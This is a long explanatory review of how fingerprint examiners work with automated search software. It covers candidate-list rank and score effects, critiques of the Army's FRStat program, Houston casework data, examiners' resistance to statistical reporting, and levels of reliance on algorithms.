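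Experts can find an explanation useful even if it may mislead them in the hardest cases. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) presents a method that links matching details in two animal photographs, such as corresponding patches of a coat. Every expert the researchers interviewed found the links useful. However, the paper warns that they may mislead for species whose members are very similar in structure. A latent print and its best look-alike in a database of millions are similar in the same way.

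An explanation in words can describe the images accurately and still have no bearing on the conclusion it accompanies, let alone on an automated matcher's score. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, pairs of faces together with the result from a separate face matcher. When the matcher had wrongly reported a match, GPT-4o frequently described real differences, such as the spacing of the eyes, and then called the pair a match anyway.

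### Likelihood ratios

A laboratory could leave the ranking unexplained and still measure how strongly a comparison supports a common source. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = probability of the evidence if the suspect is the source ÷ probability of the evidence if someone else is the source

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect is the source, and a ratio below 1 supports the alternative. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) sets out how a judge or jury should use the number:

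odds after the evidence = LR × odds before the evidence

The statistician Cedric Neumann (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, gives an example with blood types. Suppose 4 percent of people have type AB, and a bloodstain and the suspect are both AB. If the suspect left the stain, it is certain to be AB. If someone else did, the probability is 0.04. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. If the other evidence had put the odds that the suspect left the stain at 1 to 100 (a figure invented here), the match raises them to 25 to 100, a probability of 20 percent. A likelihood ratio of 25 therefore does not mean that the odds are 25 to 1 that the suspect is the source.

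For type O, which 44 percent of people have, a blood type match has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. Suppose the laboratory recorded only that the two types matched, not which type they were. Two random people have the same type about 38 percent of the time, so every match would get a ratio of 2.6, which is slightly too high for type O and far too low for AB. Neumann objects that likelihood ratios based on similarity scores lose information in the same way, because they account for how alike two prints are but not for how rare their shared features are.

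A method is calibrated if, in tests, the results to which it assigns a ratio of 100 turn up 100 times as often among mated pairs as among nonmated ones, and likewise for other ratios. The laboratory's choice of nonmated pairs matters a great deal, because prints from random strangers rarely resemble a latent print, while the top candidates from a large search usually do.

### FRStat and its critics

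The US Army Criminal Investigation Laboratory has used a program called FRStat in casework since March 2017. According to the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence's *Statistical Interpretation Software for Friction Ridge Skin Impressions (FRStat)* (2018), the program's developers were responding to critics who said examiners' conclusions lacked an empirical basis.

*FRStat* (Koertner, 2025), a presentation by one of the laboratory's examiners, explains the procedure. The examiner first compares the prints in the usual way and runs FRStat only after concluding that they are associated. The examiner marks between 5 and 15 corresponding minutiae on each print. The program lines up the two sets, measures the distance and the difference in angle between each pair of corresponding minutiae, and combines these measurements into a similarity score. It then compares the score with those of about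 2,000 mated and 2,000 nonmated pairs of prints with the same number of minutiae.

FRStat divides the percentage of mated pairs that score lower than the pair in the case by the percentage of nonmated pairs that score higher. An examiner can follow every step of this calculation, unlike those behind an AFIS score. But FRStat does not explain the AFIS ranking, because it calculates a different score using different information.

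The laboratory's reports used to express the result in words. In Koertner's example, the probability of the observed correspondence was "approximately 96,000 times greater" if the prints had the same source. Neumann objected that this describes a likelihood ratio, which FRStat does not calculate. A likelihood ratio compares how common the observed score is among mated and nonmated pairs, whereas FRStat uses the proportion of scores below it in one group and above it in the other. Neumann shows a case in which FRStat's ratio is exactly 1, which is supposed to mean neutral evidence, but the likelihood ratio is not 1. In simulations, ratios calculated FRStat's way generally overstated the strength of the evidence.

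Koertner replies that the laboratory never claimed to report a likelihood ratio, but the laboratory still consulted independent statisticians and changed its wording. A newer report states that the correspondence is greater than in 89 percent of same-source pairs, and that less than 0.71 percent of different-source pairs show greater correspondence. Dividing 89 by 0.71 gives about 125. The new version is better because the reader sees the 0.71 percent, which is the figure that matters to an innocent suspect, instead of one large ratio.

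Neumann also argues that FRStat underestimates how often prints from different people score highly, which is harder to fix than the wording. For nonmated pairs with 15 minutiae, FRStat's statistical model predicts that 0.073 percent will score above zero. Neumann counted 1.29 percent in the developers' own data, almost 18 times as many. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the high scores came from tests in which the developers had picked look-alikes. But among the 2,000 pairs used to build the model, which Neumann believes were paired at random, the share was 0.25 percent, still more than three times the prediction.

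After a database search, look-alikes are the relevant comparison. The developers searched latent prints against more than 100 million fingerprints and ran FRStat on the most similar wrong candidate for each. The laboratory treated a ratio of 10 or more as a positive association. Neumann tabulates the results for one region of the finger, with about 100 of these nonmated pairs for each number of minutiae. With nine minutiae, 17 percent of the pairs received a ratio above 100, and with 15 minutiae, 6 percent received a ratio above 10,000.

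Those rates would apply to a laboratory that relied on the number alone. The Army's examiners form an opinion first, and would presumably exclude many of the pairs by eye. But if an examiner wrongly associates a latent print with a database look-alike, FRStat is a weak safeguard, because it can also give such a pair a high ratio. Few courts have had to consider this problem. By February 2025 examiners had testified about FRStat eight times, and Koertner knew of no other laboratory that had used it in casework, although more than 80 had received a copy.

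### Whether the ranking needs an explanation

In a set of slides, Koertner responds to the question of how much statistics an examiner needs to know to use FRStat by asking how much an examiner needs to know about AFIS to use it. Most would say very little. Examiners use the ranking to decide where to look, but they base their conclusions on ridges that they can see and show to others. A detective can likewise follow up an anonymous tip without knowing the caller's reasons, provided that the evidence gathered afterwards is sufficient by itself.

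This is a good reply, but it covers only the candidates on the list. An examiner cannot tell from comparing prints why the software left somebody off. The reply also does not address the concern that opaque tools make evidence hard to challenge in court, which Swofford and Champod (2022) report from some of those involved in criminal cases.

The reply also assumes that the examiner applies the stricter standard needed for a candidate from a large database, and that the ranking does not affect what the examiner sees. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) distinguishes six levels of reliance on algorithms, from none to complete. At the levels where human judgement remains the main basis for the conclusion, any algorithm is used after the expert has formed an opinion, as FRStat is, whereas a candidate list always comes before the expert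 has formed one. The comparison is independent only if the examiner would reach the same conclusion about the same pair of prints at rank 1 and at rank 9. Researchers can test this by moving a candidate up and down the list.

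## Reading the candidate list: what rank and score do to judgement

Dror and Wertheim tested whether a candidate's rank affects working fingerprint examiners' conclusions in 2009–2011, and their work is still the main evidence on the question. Their report covers three experiments. A journal article, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), presents the first. In that experiment, examiners spent longest on the first candidate and made most of their few false identifications near the top of the list, but they missed the true match about as often wherever it was placed.

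### Moving the true match

All 23 examiners did casework in forensic laboratories, and 11 were certified by their professional body, the International Association for Identification. They compared the prints through the remote system they used for routine work and did not know they were in a study, which is important because people who know that a ranking is part of an experiment may stop believing it.

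Dror and Wertheim used 160 latent prints of medium or low quality, each with a known exemplar from the same finger. They searched a database of just over 3,000 tenprint files with NIST software to get a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each print. They made five versions of every list. One lacked the true match, and the other four placed it first, near the top (second of 10 or third of 20), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth), or last. Each examiner received one version of each list and had to give a conclusion on every candidate, even after finding a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200 across 3,680 lists.

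The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27.4 percent. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Place of the true match | Times shown | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 241 | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 304 | 86 | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 304 | 95 | 31.3% |
| Last | 304 | 80 | 26.3% |

About 273 of the misses were false exclusions and 229 were inconclusive answers. Some of the inconclusive answers may have been reasonable, given the quality of the prints.

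Position had no significant overall effect on misses (p = .336; chance alone would produce differences this large about a third of the time). Examiners missed 28.6 percent of the true matches placed below rank 1, compared with 26.2 percent of those at rank 1. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points fewer misses below rank 1 to 6.5 points more. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

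Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was first on the list than when the same print was lower down. Dror and Wertheim take this as evidence that rank changes how examiners work. But if examiners went down the list in order, they got to know the latent print during the first comparison, which would take extra time even if they ignored the ranking.

Quick comparisons produced more misses, and rank made more difference when the comparison was quick (p = .007 for the interaction). The fitted model gives the log-odds of a miss, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of a miss divided by the chance of no miss:

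true match at rank 1: log-odds = 0.62 − 0.31 × ln(t)

true match lower down: log-odds = 1.97 − 0.59 × ln(t)

Here t is the comparison time. The report does not state its unit, but seconds give sensible results. On that assumption, an examiner who spent 30 seconds on the true match would miss it 39 percent of the time at rank 1 and 49 percent at lower ranks. At a little over two minutes, both rates would be about 29 percent. At five minutes, the predicted miss rate is slightly higher at rank 1, at 24 percent compared with 20 percent at lower ranks. These opposite effects help explain why position made so little difference overall.

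The interaction is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The examiners chose how long to spend, so a short comparison may mean the pair already looked unpromising. Dror and Wertheim warn that the link between time and error is only a correlation. They also decided to compare rank 1 with all other positions after seeing that rank 1 stood out in the timings. Their third experiment, which used new prints, found no overall effect of position on misses (p = .884) or comparison time (p = .299).

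### False identifications near the top

The examiners made 49 false identifications in the first experiment, fewer than one per 1,000 nonmated comparisons. The errors clustered at ranks 1 and 2. In the fitted models, the odds of a false identification fell by about 35 percent with each step down a list of 10 candidates, and by about 42 percent with each step down a list of 20.

Many of these errors may have been slips. In some lists an examiner reported two or more identifications, although the examiners knew that a list could contain only one true match. Examiners suggested that this happened when someone double-clicked or pressed the wrong button. When Dror and Wertheim removed the errors in those lists, 12 errors remained, or about one for every 300 lists. These still clustered near the top, but the trend was statistically significant only for lists of 10 (p = .007; for lists of 20, p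 = .090).

Removing the slips is debatable. An examiner who expects little from most candidates may pay less attention and press the wrong button, in which case the slip is partly an effect of the list. The safest course is to report totals with and without the slips, as Dror and Wertheim do.

Four times in the lists of 20, an examiner made a false identification although the true match was lower on the same list. All four were among the suspected slips, so each came from a list in which the examiner had reported more than one identification and may have identified the true match as well. They are therefore not clear evidence of deference, in which an examiner accepts a high-ranked look-alike and overlooks the right person further down. The remaining errors of this kind were all near the top of lists of 10, and there were too few to establish a trend (p = .100).

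### Position or similarity

The first experiment moved only the true match and left the wrong candidates in the order the search software had given them, from most to least similar. The wrong candidates near the top were therefore usually the closest look-alikes, and an examiner who had never seen the ranking might have made the same mistakes.

Dror and Wertheim reply that if similarity were the cause, false identifications would occur only in lists without the true match, since the true match is the most similar print. This does not follow, because the examiners judged each candidate separately, and an examiner can mistake a look-alike at rank 1 for the match before reaching the true match at rank 15. The examiners also missed more than a quarter of the true matches, so they did not always recognise the better candidate when they reached it.

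Similarity alone can produce this kind of pattern, at least with faces. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs. Most pairs showed different people whom face recognition software had scored as highly similar. The volunteers saw no rank, score or computer decision. When the photographs showed different people, the volunteers judged them to be the same person 8.5 percent of the time in the lowest of three similarity bands and 21 percent of the time in the highest. A ranked list would have put the pairs from the highest band first, and the higher error rate on those pairs would have looked like an effect of rank.

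Separating the two explanations requires lists in which the wrong candidates are shuffled too. Dror and Wertheim included some in their second experiment, although the methods section of their report mentions only changes to the scores. In the reordered lists, they assigned prints to ranks and scores at random. If only similarity mattered, false identifications should have been spread evenly from top to bottom of these lists.

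Examiners made 31 false identifications in the second experiment, and these again clustered near the top of the list (p < .001 for both list lengths). But the published analysis combined reordered lists with lists in their original order. It did not test whether the effect of position differed between them, because 31 errors were too few to estimate a difference.

There is some indirect evidence that position mattered. In lists of 10, reordering multiplied the odds of a false identification by about 3.4 (p = .025). If half the lists were reordered, roughly 12 of the 16 errors in lists of 10 came from reordered ones. If those 12 had been spread evenly over the ten places, the model would probably not have shown the odds falling by 70 percent with each step down. But this reasoning is fragile, because the model also adjusts for comparison time and the analysis did not remove possible slips.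 In lists of 20, reordering had no significant effect, and the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The result for missed matches, based on 304 errors, is clearer. Reordering the list raised the odds of missing the true match by about 47 percent (p = .004). It did not alter the prints, but it gave the true match a random rank and, on average, a score about half as high, so examiners apparently relied on rank, score or both. In the third experiment, however, reordering had no overall effect on misses (p = .568), so even this result was not replicated.

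In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) propose shuffling the candidate list and removing the scores. This could remove an effect of position, but the list would still contain the close look-alikes.

### Scores

Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank influences examiners more than scores do, but their results only partly support this. To test the effect of scores, they widened the gaps between scores in some lists so that a high-scoring candidate stood out more. This had no significant overall effect on misses in the second experiment (p = .186) or the third (p = .467).

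But the score shown next to the true match did make a difference. In the second experiment, examiners were less likely to miss a true match with a high score, especially when they compared it quickly. Dror and Wertheim suggest that the examiners tended to defer to the score. In the third experiment, examiners spent longer on true matches with higher scores, whereas position no longer predicted comparison time. This result for comparison time is the opposite of the general conclusion. The researchers also fitted a more complex model to the misses in the third experiment. It showed several interactions, but it is a poor basis for any firm claim about scores, because some of its main estimates contradicted the researchers' predictions and they had selected its terms by a stepwise search.

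Stewart and Kukucka (2025) assigned scores at random in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, but they tested members of the public on faces rather than examiners on fingerprints. The 149 online participants compared a photograph of a criminal with three candidates, all presumably innocent, that face recognition software had supposedly found. On average, participants rated a candidate's similarity to the criminal at 4.21 out of 7 when the score was 98, 3.58 when it was 90 and 3.20 when it was 84.

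The scores did not affect whom participants chose. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5 percent chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8 percent the middle one and 33.6 percent the lowest. A number can evidently change how alike two faces seem without changing the decision. The candidate with a score of 98 was always listed first and the one with 84 last, so the experiment tested score and position together. Most participants did badly on an attention check, which may have weakened any effect.

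A score may do less harm than a plain verdict. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave members of the public either the software's similarity score for a pair of faces or only its decision, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Like the plain decision, a rank leaves out information that scores would give, because it doesn't show whether the first candidate beat the second by a wide or narrow margin.

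### Expectation, effort and rare matches

Examiners have good reason to expect the right person at rank 1 more often than at lower ranks. Dror and Wertheim note that most hits in casework are at the top of the list. In the earlier example of a laboratory that runs 1,000 searches, the right person is at rank 1 in about 199 of them and at any lower rank in at most one or two. The expectation also had some basis in the first experiment, where the true match was at rank 1 in a quarter of the lists.

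The expectation becomes a problem when it makes doubtful ridge detail look like agreement, because the examiner then reports a finding that came partly from the software as if it came from the ridges alone. It can also lead an examiner to dismiss a lower-ranked candidate too soon.

Longer lists may encourage examiners to put in less effort and give up too soon. Examiners in the first experiment spent less time per true match in lists of 20 than in lists of 10, although they did not miss significantly more. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Heyer and colleagues with Australian government employees who examined faces professionally. With lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates, longer lists led to more wrong selections and fewer correct ones. But faster judgements were more accurate in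 that study, the reverse of what Dror and Wertheim found. People may decide quickly because they are careless or because the answer is obvious, and recording only their time does not distinguish between the two.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) instead controlled the viewing time, showing 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then answered again. Seeing the system's decision improved their accuracy most when they had viewed the faces for only 2 seconds. When the system was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones at all three viewing times. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that proved too easy to match, showed a similar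 pattern that was not statistically significant.

These results make it more plausible that examiners rely more on the list when they are hurried. However, judging a pair of faces in a few seconds is very different from comparing fingerprints without a time limit, and the simulated system gave an explicit answer on every pair.

Examiners could also treat candidates differently because matches are rare. People who search for something uncommon, such as a weapon in luggage, miss it more often than they would if it were common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Growns, Dunn and colleagues tested this effect with real fingerprints in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (2022), but their participants were forensic science trainees and untrained people. Each participant judged 100 pairs of prints and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

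| Share of pairs that matched | Nonmated pairs judged a match | Mated pairs judged a non-match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 29% |
| 90% | 70% | 13% |

Participants answered "match" more readily when most pairs matched, but they did not become significantly worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Trainees were as susceptible to this shift as novices, and having participants rate the similarity of separate areas of the print did not help. The very high error rates show that these participants were far less skilled than qualified examiners, so only the direction of the change is informative.

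Growns and colleagues think examiners in casework probably see more matching pairs than non-matching ones, which would encourage false identifications. In a candidate list, most pairs don't match. A real list contains at most one true source, often none, and only 3.3 percent of the comparisons in Dror and Wertheim's first experiment were mated. The more likely effect is therefore a habit of excluding people. When only 10 percent of pairs matched in Growns and Kukucka's *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, the participants, who were also untrained, tended to miss more of the matches.

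An examiner could show both tendencies on one list. Matches are fairly common at rank 1 and very rare at rank 9, so an examiner might become readier to identify the first candidate and readier to dismiss the ninth. These habits would produce false identifications near the top and missed matches further down, and they would be hard to distinguish from trust in the software, because the examiner would have learned both from the same casework. None of these experiments varied how often matches occurred at each rank, so the idea remains untested.

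### From 3,000 files to a national database

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with working fingerprint examiners, and later papers sometimes overstate its results. The first experiment changed the position of only the true match, and examiners were not significantly more likely to identify it at rank 1. Stewart and Kukucka, for instance, write instead that the researchers randomised the order of the search results and that examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top.

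The small database also limits how far the experiment's results apply to casework, because it probably supplied few close look-alikes. To test the effect of database size, Argueta and colleagues had 104 students memorise a face and then try to pick it out of a police-style photo lineup. Lineups without the right person included the most similar stranger that software could find. Students wrongly picked this stranger in about 8 percent of lineups when the software had searched 500 images, 9 percent with 5,000 and 20 percent with 24,000. Recognising a face from memory differs from comparing two prints side by side, but a larger database supplies closer look-alikes in the same way.

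False identifications would therefore probably be more common in lists from a national database. The effect of rank might also grow, since closer look-alikes bring more comparisons near the examiner's threshold. The first experiment cannot show by how much.

A computer's wrong suggestion can mislead even trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The review reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

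Fingerprint examiners in the first experiment by Dror and Wertheim resisted far better. A wrong candidate was at rank 1 in 2,760 lists. Even if all 49 false identifications had been at rank 1, the examiners would have accepted fewer than 2 percent of those candidates. The comparison favours the examiners, because a candidate list is not a claim that anyone on it is a match, and because most of the wrong candidates' prints probably looked little like the latent print.

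## Pressure to accept the computer's candidate, and reasons examiners resist it

Fingerprint examiners routinely let a computer choose which prints they look at, but many object when a computer measures how strong a match is. Surveys and interviews since 2018 give good evidence of that objection, but there is much less evidence on whether busy examiners accept doubtful candidates because the software suggested them. In the one large set of casework records that researchers have analysed in detail, examiners usually turned down the computer's candidates.

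### A year of searches in Houston

*A Field Analysis of Laboratory Case Processing* (Gardner, Kelley and Neuman, 2021) covers every latent print case that the Houston Forensic Science Center, a large crime laboratory, reported in 2018. The laboratory's 17 examiners looked at 20,494 prints from 2,975 cases and judged 44.8 percent of the prints good enough to search. They ran 11,812 searches, more than one for some prints, because they could use a county, state or federal system. Of these searches, 22.2 percent led to a potential identification.

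In the other 77.8 percent, examiners found nobody they considered a potential match. Examiners who simply deferred to the software would probably have accepted far more candidates, since it ranks someone first in every search. Rejecting the candidates was also often correct. *Shining a Light on Black Box Studies* (2022), from CSAFE, a university research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a separate test in which Houston's quality staff slipped 376 prints into ordinary casework. The true source was among the top ten candidates for only 41.7 percent of the prints that examiners searched.

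Gardner and colleagues compared 14 examiners in the same laboratory and found large differences. The strictest judged 35.8 percent of prints good enough to search, and the most lenient 56.5 percent. The share of searches in which an examiner accepted a candidate ranged from 13.3 to 27.1 percent. Chance cannot explain all of this variation, because it would usually leave an examiner who ran 450 searches within four percentage points of the average. Gibb and Riemen point out that agencies set their own rules on which prints are suitable for searching, but that does not explain the differences here, since all 14 examiners worked for one agency.

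Some of the variation may come from the cases, since an examiner who happened to receive clearer prints would search more of them and find more matches. The figures also don't show which examiners were right, because nobody knows for certain who left a casework print. The examiner at 13.3 percent may have missed matches that a colleague would have found, or the one at 27.1 percent may have accepted some similar prints from the wrong people.

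Results differed even more between systems. According to CSAFE's *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (2020), searches of the county and federal systems were each nearly five times more likely than searches of the state system to produce a potential identification. The three systems used different software, but they also held different people's prints. Examiners may also have sent them different latent prints, for example by trying the state system after the county one had found nothing. The comparison therefore does not show that the state's software was worse.

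Houston called an accepted candidate a "preliminary AFIS association" and reported it as an investigative lead, according to *Latent print comparison and examiner conclusions* (2020), by the same researchers. An examiner's readiness to accept candidates could therefore affect whom the police investigated, even before a final identification.

### Where the pressure comes from

Several pressures could still make an examiner readier to accept a doubtful candidate, and the evidence for them is uneven.

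Laboratory managers confirm that the workload is heavy. For *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, Swofford and Champod (2022) interviewed 15 people with senior or influential roles in American forensic science and criminal justice, including three directors of big-city laboratories. One director described laboratories as "under so much pressure to get casework done" that they had no time for research. Another valued algorithms as a "force multiplier" that could help a limited number of analysts keep up. These remarks are evidence of work pressure but not of its effect on fingerprint conclusions, and the three directors had made their careers mainly in trace evidence, toxicology and chemistry. The evidence linking workload to deference comes from experiments such as Hua and colleagues' test of hurried face matching.

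There is no direct evidence of how turnaround targets affect examiners, only argument. A deadline could lead an examiner to settle for a plausible candidate or to reject candidates hastily. An examiner who identifies someone has to document the match and have a colleague verify it, whereas a search that finds nobody often ends there. A target based on the number of finished cases might therefore produce more missed matches than false identifications.

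People could also stop checking a tool's results because it has a good record. Experiments with people other than fingerprint examiners offer some support for this. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), members of the public matched faces with help from a simulated recognition system, and their trust in automation rose after they used it. The researchers thought that professionals who regularly work with such systems might trust them even more, but called this speculative.

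Osborne, who studies human factors at a New Zealand forensic institute, applies a similar argument to forensic laboratories in the 2026 article *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*. The article warns that people become complacent when a tool's past success leads them to expect the right answer. It offers no data from examiners, whom Osborne was still surveying and interviewing. AFIS may be a poor example of the danger, because its users often see it fail. An examiner in Houston who found nobody in three out of four searches had regular reminders that the top candidate could be wrong.

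Examiners' wish to solve a serious case is better documented. For the doctoral thesis *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?*, Charlton (2011) collected examiners' accounts of their work. They spoke about solving crimes, the importance of a case, finding a match, the need for closure, and fear. Charlton concluded that examiners are emotionally driven and motivated to get results, and that these motives affect their decision thresholds.

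The motives can make an examiner more or less likely to accept the computer's candidate. An examiner who badly wants a result may see agreement in poor ridge detail, while one who dreads a public mistake may call the same comparison inconclusive. Charlton also reviewed how 13 examiners used AFIS in live casework on routine and major crime. Search habits can show where examiners put their effort, but not whether a strong motive led any of them to identify the wrong person. In Houston, according to CSAFE, examiners were slightly more likely to judge a print searchable if the case involved a crime against a person. They may sensibly have tried harder in those cases, or the cases may have produced better prints.

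Finally, an examiner may defer to the computer because it is hard to argue with a system that gives no reasons. Osborne advises laboratories to ask, before they buy a tool, what will happen when a human disagrees with it. So far the case for this pressure rests on argument rather than evidence. The pressure seems weak for candidate lists, because an examiner who rejects the top-ranked candidate need only point to a difference in the ridges. It would be stronger if a program reported strong statistical support for a match that the examiner doubted.

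### Identity, skill and responsibility

Examiners' resistance is easier to document, because researchers have asked them about it directly. Swofford, Cole and King (2021), in *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many*, surveyed 301 examiners in 2018 about reporting matches as probabilities. Almost all reported matches categorically, for example by stating that two prints came from the same source. Of the 265 categorical reporters who answered the question, 58 percent thought a shift to probabilities was inappropriate and 32 percent thought it was appropriate. Only about 18 percent of the examiners invited took part, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole profession. The questions were also about statistical language, not candidate lists, and an examiner who dislikes statistical language could still rely heavily on a candidate list.

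Some of the opposition comes from professional identity. One respondent argued that if examiners spoke only of probability, "there is no need for fingerprint examiners". Another felt that the profession was weakening its testimony and doing victims a disservice. One laboratory director whom Swofford and Champod interviewed had also met resistance from experts who thought algorithms would take their expertise away.

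The profession's rules encouraged certainty. From 1979 to 2010 the International Association for Identification opposed testimony about "possible, probable, or likely" identifications and threatened to revoke the certification of members who gave it. By 2018 only 15 percent of respondents feared losing their certification, but many had trained under the old rule.

Some reasons for distrusting statistics are better than others. Swofford and colleagues sorted the written comments of 154 opponents, and the most common worry, raised by 36 of them, was confusing juries. Another 26 thought the statistical models were not ready, and 6 said the models do not capture all the information in a print. Neumann's criticisms of FRStat, the Army laboratory's program, give both of these objections some support. But 14 opponents believed that an examiner can eliminate uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile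 with the errors that working examiners made in Dror and Wertheim's experiments. Only 4 expressed general scepticism about statistics or its models.

The fear that examiners will lose skill is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Osborne reports handing over more drafting and sense-making to AI tools than intended, and worries that forensic scientists could likewise lose the experience that lets them recognise a tool's mistakes. In fingerprint work, better searching could cause this loss by showing examiners fewer look-alikes, which gives them less practice in rejecting them. The FBI Laboratory's examiners now compare fewer candidates per search than they used to, but it is not known whether this has made anyone worse at the job.

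A more practical reason for caution is that examiners are legally responsible for their opinions, even when they rely on a computer model. Expert witnesses usually explain an opinion by pointing to the features they considered. *From understanding to justifying* (2024) contrasts this with deep-learning models, which researchers can validate but which lack the explainable statistics that helped courts accept DNA software. In the 2018 survey, 44 percent of categorical reporters said they did not understand probabilities well enough to testify about them properly. Those examiners are prudent to decline to use a number, even an accurate one, but training would be a better solution.

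### When resistance costs accuracy

Doctors and psychologists have resisted algorithms for similar reasons, and Swofford and Champod (2021) argue in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* that fingerprint examiners can learn from the results. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules consistently did better. A later review of 136 studies put the average advantage of such rules at about 10 percent, but many experts went on trusting their own judgement.

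Expertise and high stakes can increase this resistance. In experiments that Swofford and Champod describe, people who had expertise, or thought they had, used a helpful decision rule less than others did, and they performed worse but were more confident. Offering people a reward for accuracy also made them use the rule less and perform worse. If examiners react in the same way, a serious case could make them less willing to rely on a computer, which is the opposite of what the argument about pressure implies.

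People also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In another set of experiments, participants who had watched an algorithm make errors tended to choose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the human do worse. They were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, although their adjustments often made the answers less accurate.

None of these experiments involved fingerprints, but Swofford and Champod cite research in which forensic practitioners could take an algorithm's output into account and tended to disregard it. Disregarding the output reduces accuracy only if the algorithm adds something to the examiner's judgement. It clearly does in searches of millions of records, but the benefit is less certain in deciding whether a close look-alike is a match, given FRStat's high ratios for some database look-alikes. An examiner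 would often be right not to change an exclusion because of FRStat, but ignoring a low score after a doubtful identification would mean missing a useful warning.

### Six levels of reliance on algorithms

Swofford and Champod describe six levels of automation, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Several levels combine the examiner and the computer, whereas people debating automation often assume that one or the other must decide. The definitions in the table are Swofford and Champod's, and the fingerprint examples are illustrations.

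| Level | Who decides | Fingerprint example | What the human decision adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No algorithm | The examiner alone | An examiner compares an AFIS candidate with the latent print and identifies it by eye | The entire judgement that the prints match |
| 1: Algorithm assistance | The examiner, who may consult software afterwards | After an identification, the examiner runs a statistical program and is free to ignore the result | The judgement, and the choice of whether to heed a warning |
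| 2: Algorithm quality control | The examiner first, followed by a compulsory software check | The laboratory reports an identification only if the program's score reaches a set minimum | An opinion formed without knowing the score |
| 3: Algorithm-informed evaluation | Software first, then the examiner | The examiner sees the program's score before comparing the ridges | A check on features that the program leaves out |
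| 4: Algorithm-dominated evaluation | Software, under an expert's supervision | The examiner checks that the print is suitable and correctly entered, and the laboratory reports the program's result | Control over how the program is used |
| 5: Algorithm only | Software alone | A system matches an arrested person's ten clean prints to an existing record | Nothing in the individual case |

Swofford and Champod place ordinary AFIS work at Level 0 because the software searches for candidates without evaluating the match. The examiner's conclusion therefore doesn't formally rest on the software, but the candidate list can still influence the examiner.

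At Level 1, an examiner can try a program without having to trust it. But the examiners most confident in a wrong identification may be the least likely to run the program or accept its result. Level 2 removes that choice, and if the program does not support the examiner's opinion, the laboratory must resolve the conflict under a written procedure. The Army laboratory uses FRStat in a similar way.

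Levels 2 and 3 both require the examiner and the program to agree before the laboratory reports an identification, but the order in which they assess the prints affects how well this protects against false identifications. Suppose an examiner wrongly identifies 1 in 100 look-alikes and a program wrongly supports 10 in 100 (both rates are invented). If their errors are independent, 1 look-alike in 1,000 gets past both. If the program supports every look-alike that the examiner wrongly identifies, the rate stays at 1 in 100. Their errors are likely to overlap somewhat at either level, because a strong resemblance can lead both to the wrong result. The overlap could be greater at Level 3, since the examiner already knows the score and may look for ridge detail that fits it.

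Requiring agreement also means that the laboratory reports fewer correct identifications. If the examiner would identify 80 of 100 mated pairs and the program independently supports 90 percent of those, the laboratory reports only 72. Level 3 may recover some of the missed identifications, because an examiner who sees a high score can take a second look at a print that seemed too poor to use. A laboratory therefore has to choose between keeping the check more independent and giving the examiner more information.

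At Level 4 the examiner no longer gives an opinion on the match. A supervising examiner can catch a smudged image or a badly marked feature, but not a wrong answer from a good image. Osborne's warning that oversight can become symbolic applies most directly here, since an examiner could approve every result without understanding any of them. At Level 5 people contribute only before and after the decision, by testing the software, setting its threshold and dealing with complaints.

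For fingerprint comparison, Swofford and Champod recommend a short trial at Level 1 and then a move to Level 2 or 3. They considered Level 4 technically possible but likely to unsettle examiners, because the available programs did not account for every feature an examiner uses. They thought Level 5 impractical for latent prints. Search software has improved since 2021, but its misses on NIST's capture-challenge prints still support their view of Level 5.

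### Where software already declares a match

Software confirms identities without an examiner in most ten-finger checks, including the FBI's. Clean prints make errors less likely, and anyone the system mistakes for someone else can give a new set. Having an examiner decide every check would add little accuracy and much delay, so it makes sense to reserve examiners for the doubtful cases.

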